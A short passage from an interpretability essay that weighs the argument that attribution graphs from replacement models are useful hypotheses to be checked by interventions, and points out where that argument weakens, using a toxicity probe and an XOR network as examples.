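A graph can be useful without being faithful in every detail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, which scientists study in place of the species they care about. On this view, a graph is only a hypothesis until an intervention in the original model confirms it, and it is useful if it suggests the right experiment.

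This defence works well for many practical questions. If a graph suggests that a toxicity probe responds to exclamation marks, a researcher can add and remove exclamation marks in a few hundred texts and measure the probe's real score, which doesn't depend on the dictionary. If the score doesn't change, the graph was wrong, but the error has done little harm.

The defence is weaker for untested claims. A successful intervention confirms one path on the prompts tried, but it doesn't confirm the hundreds of other edges in the graph or show that the path holds for other kinds of text. An unfaithful graph may also give researchers no reason to run the experiment that would expose the error. For example, nothing in the CLT's graph of the XOR network would lead a researcher to look for the missing AND step, and every feature in it would still look relevant to the answer.
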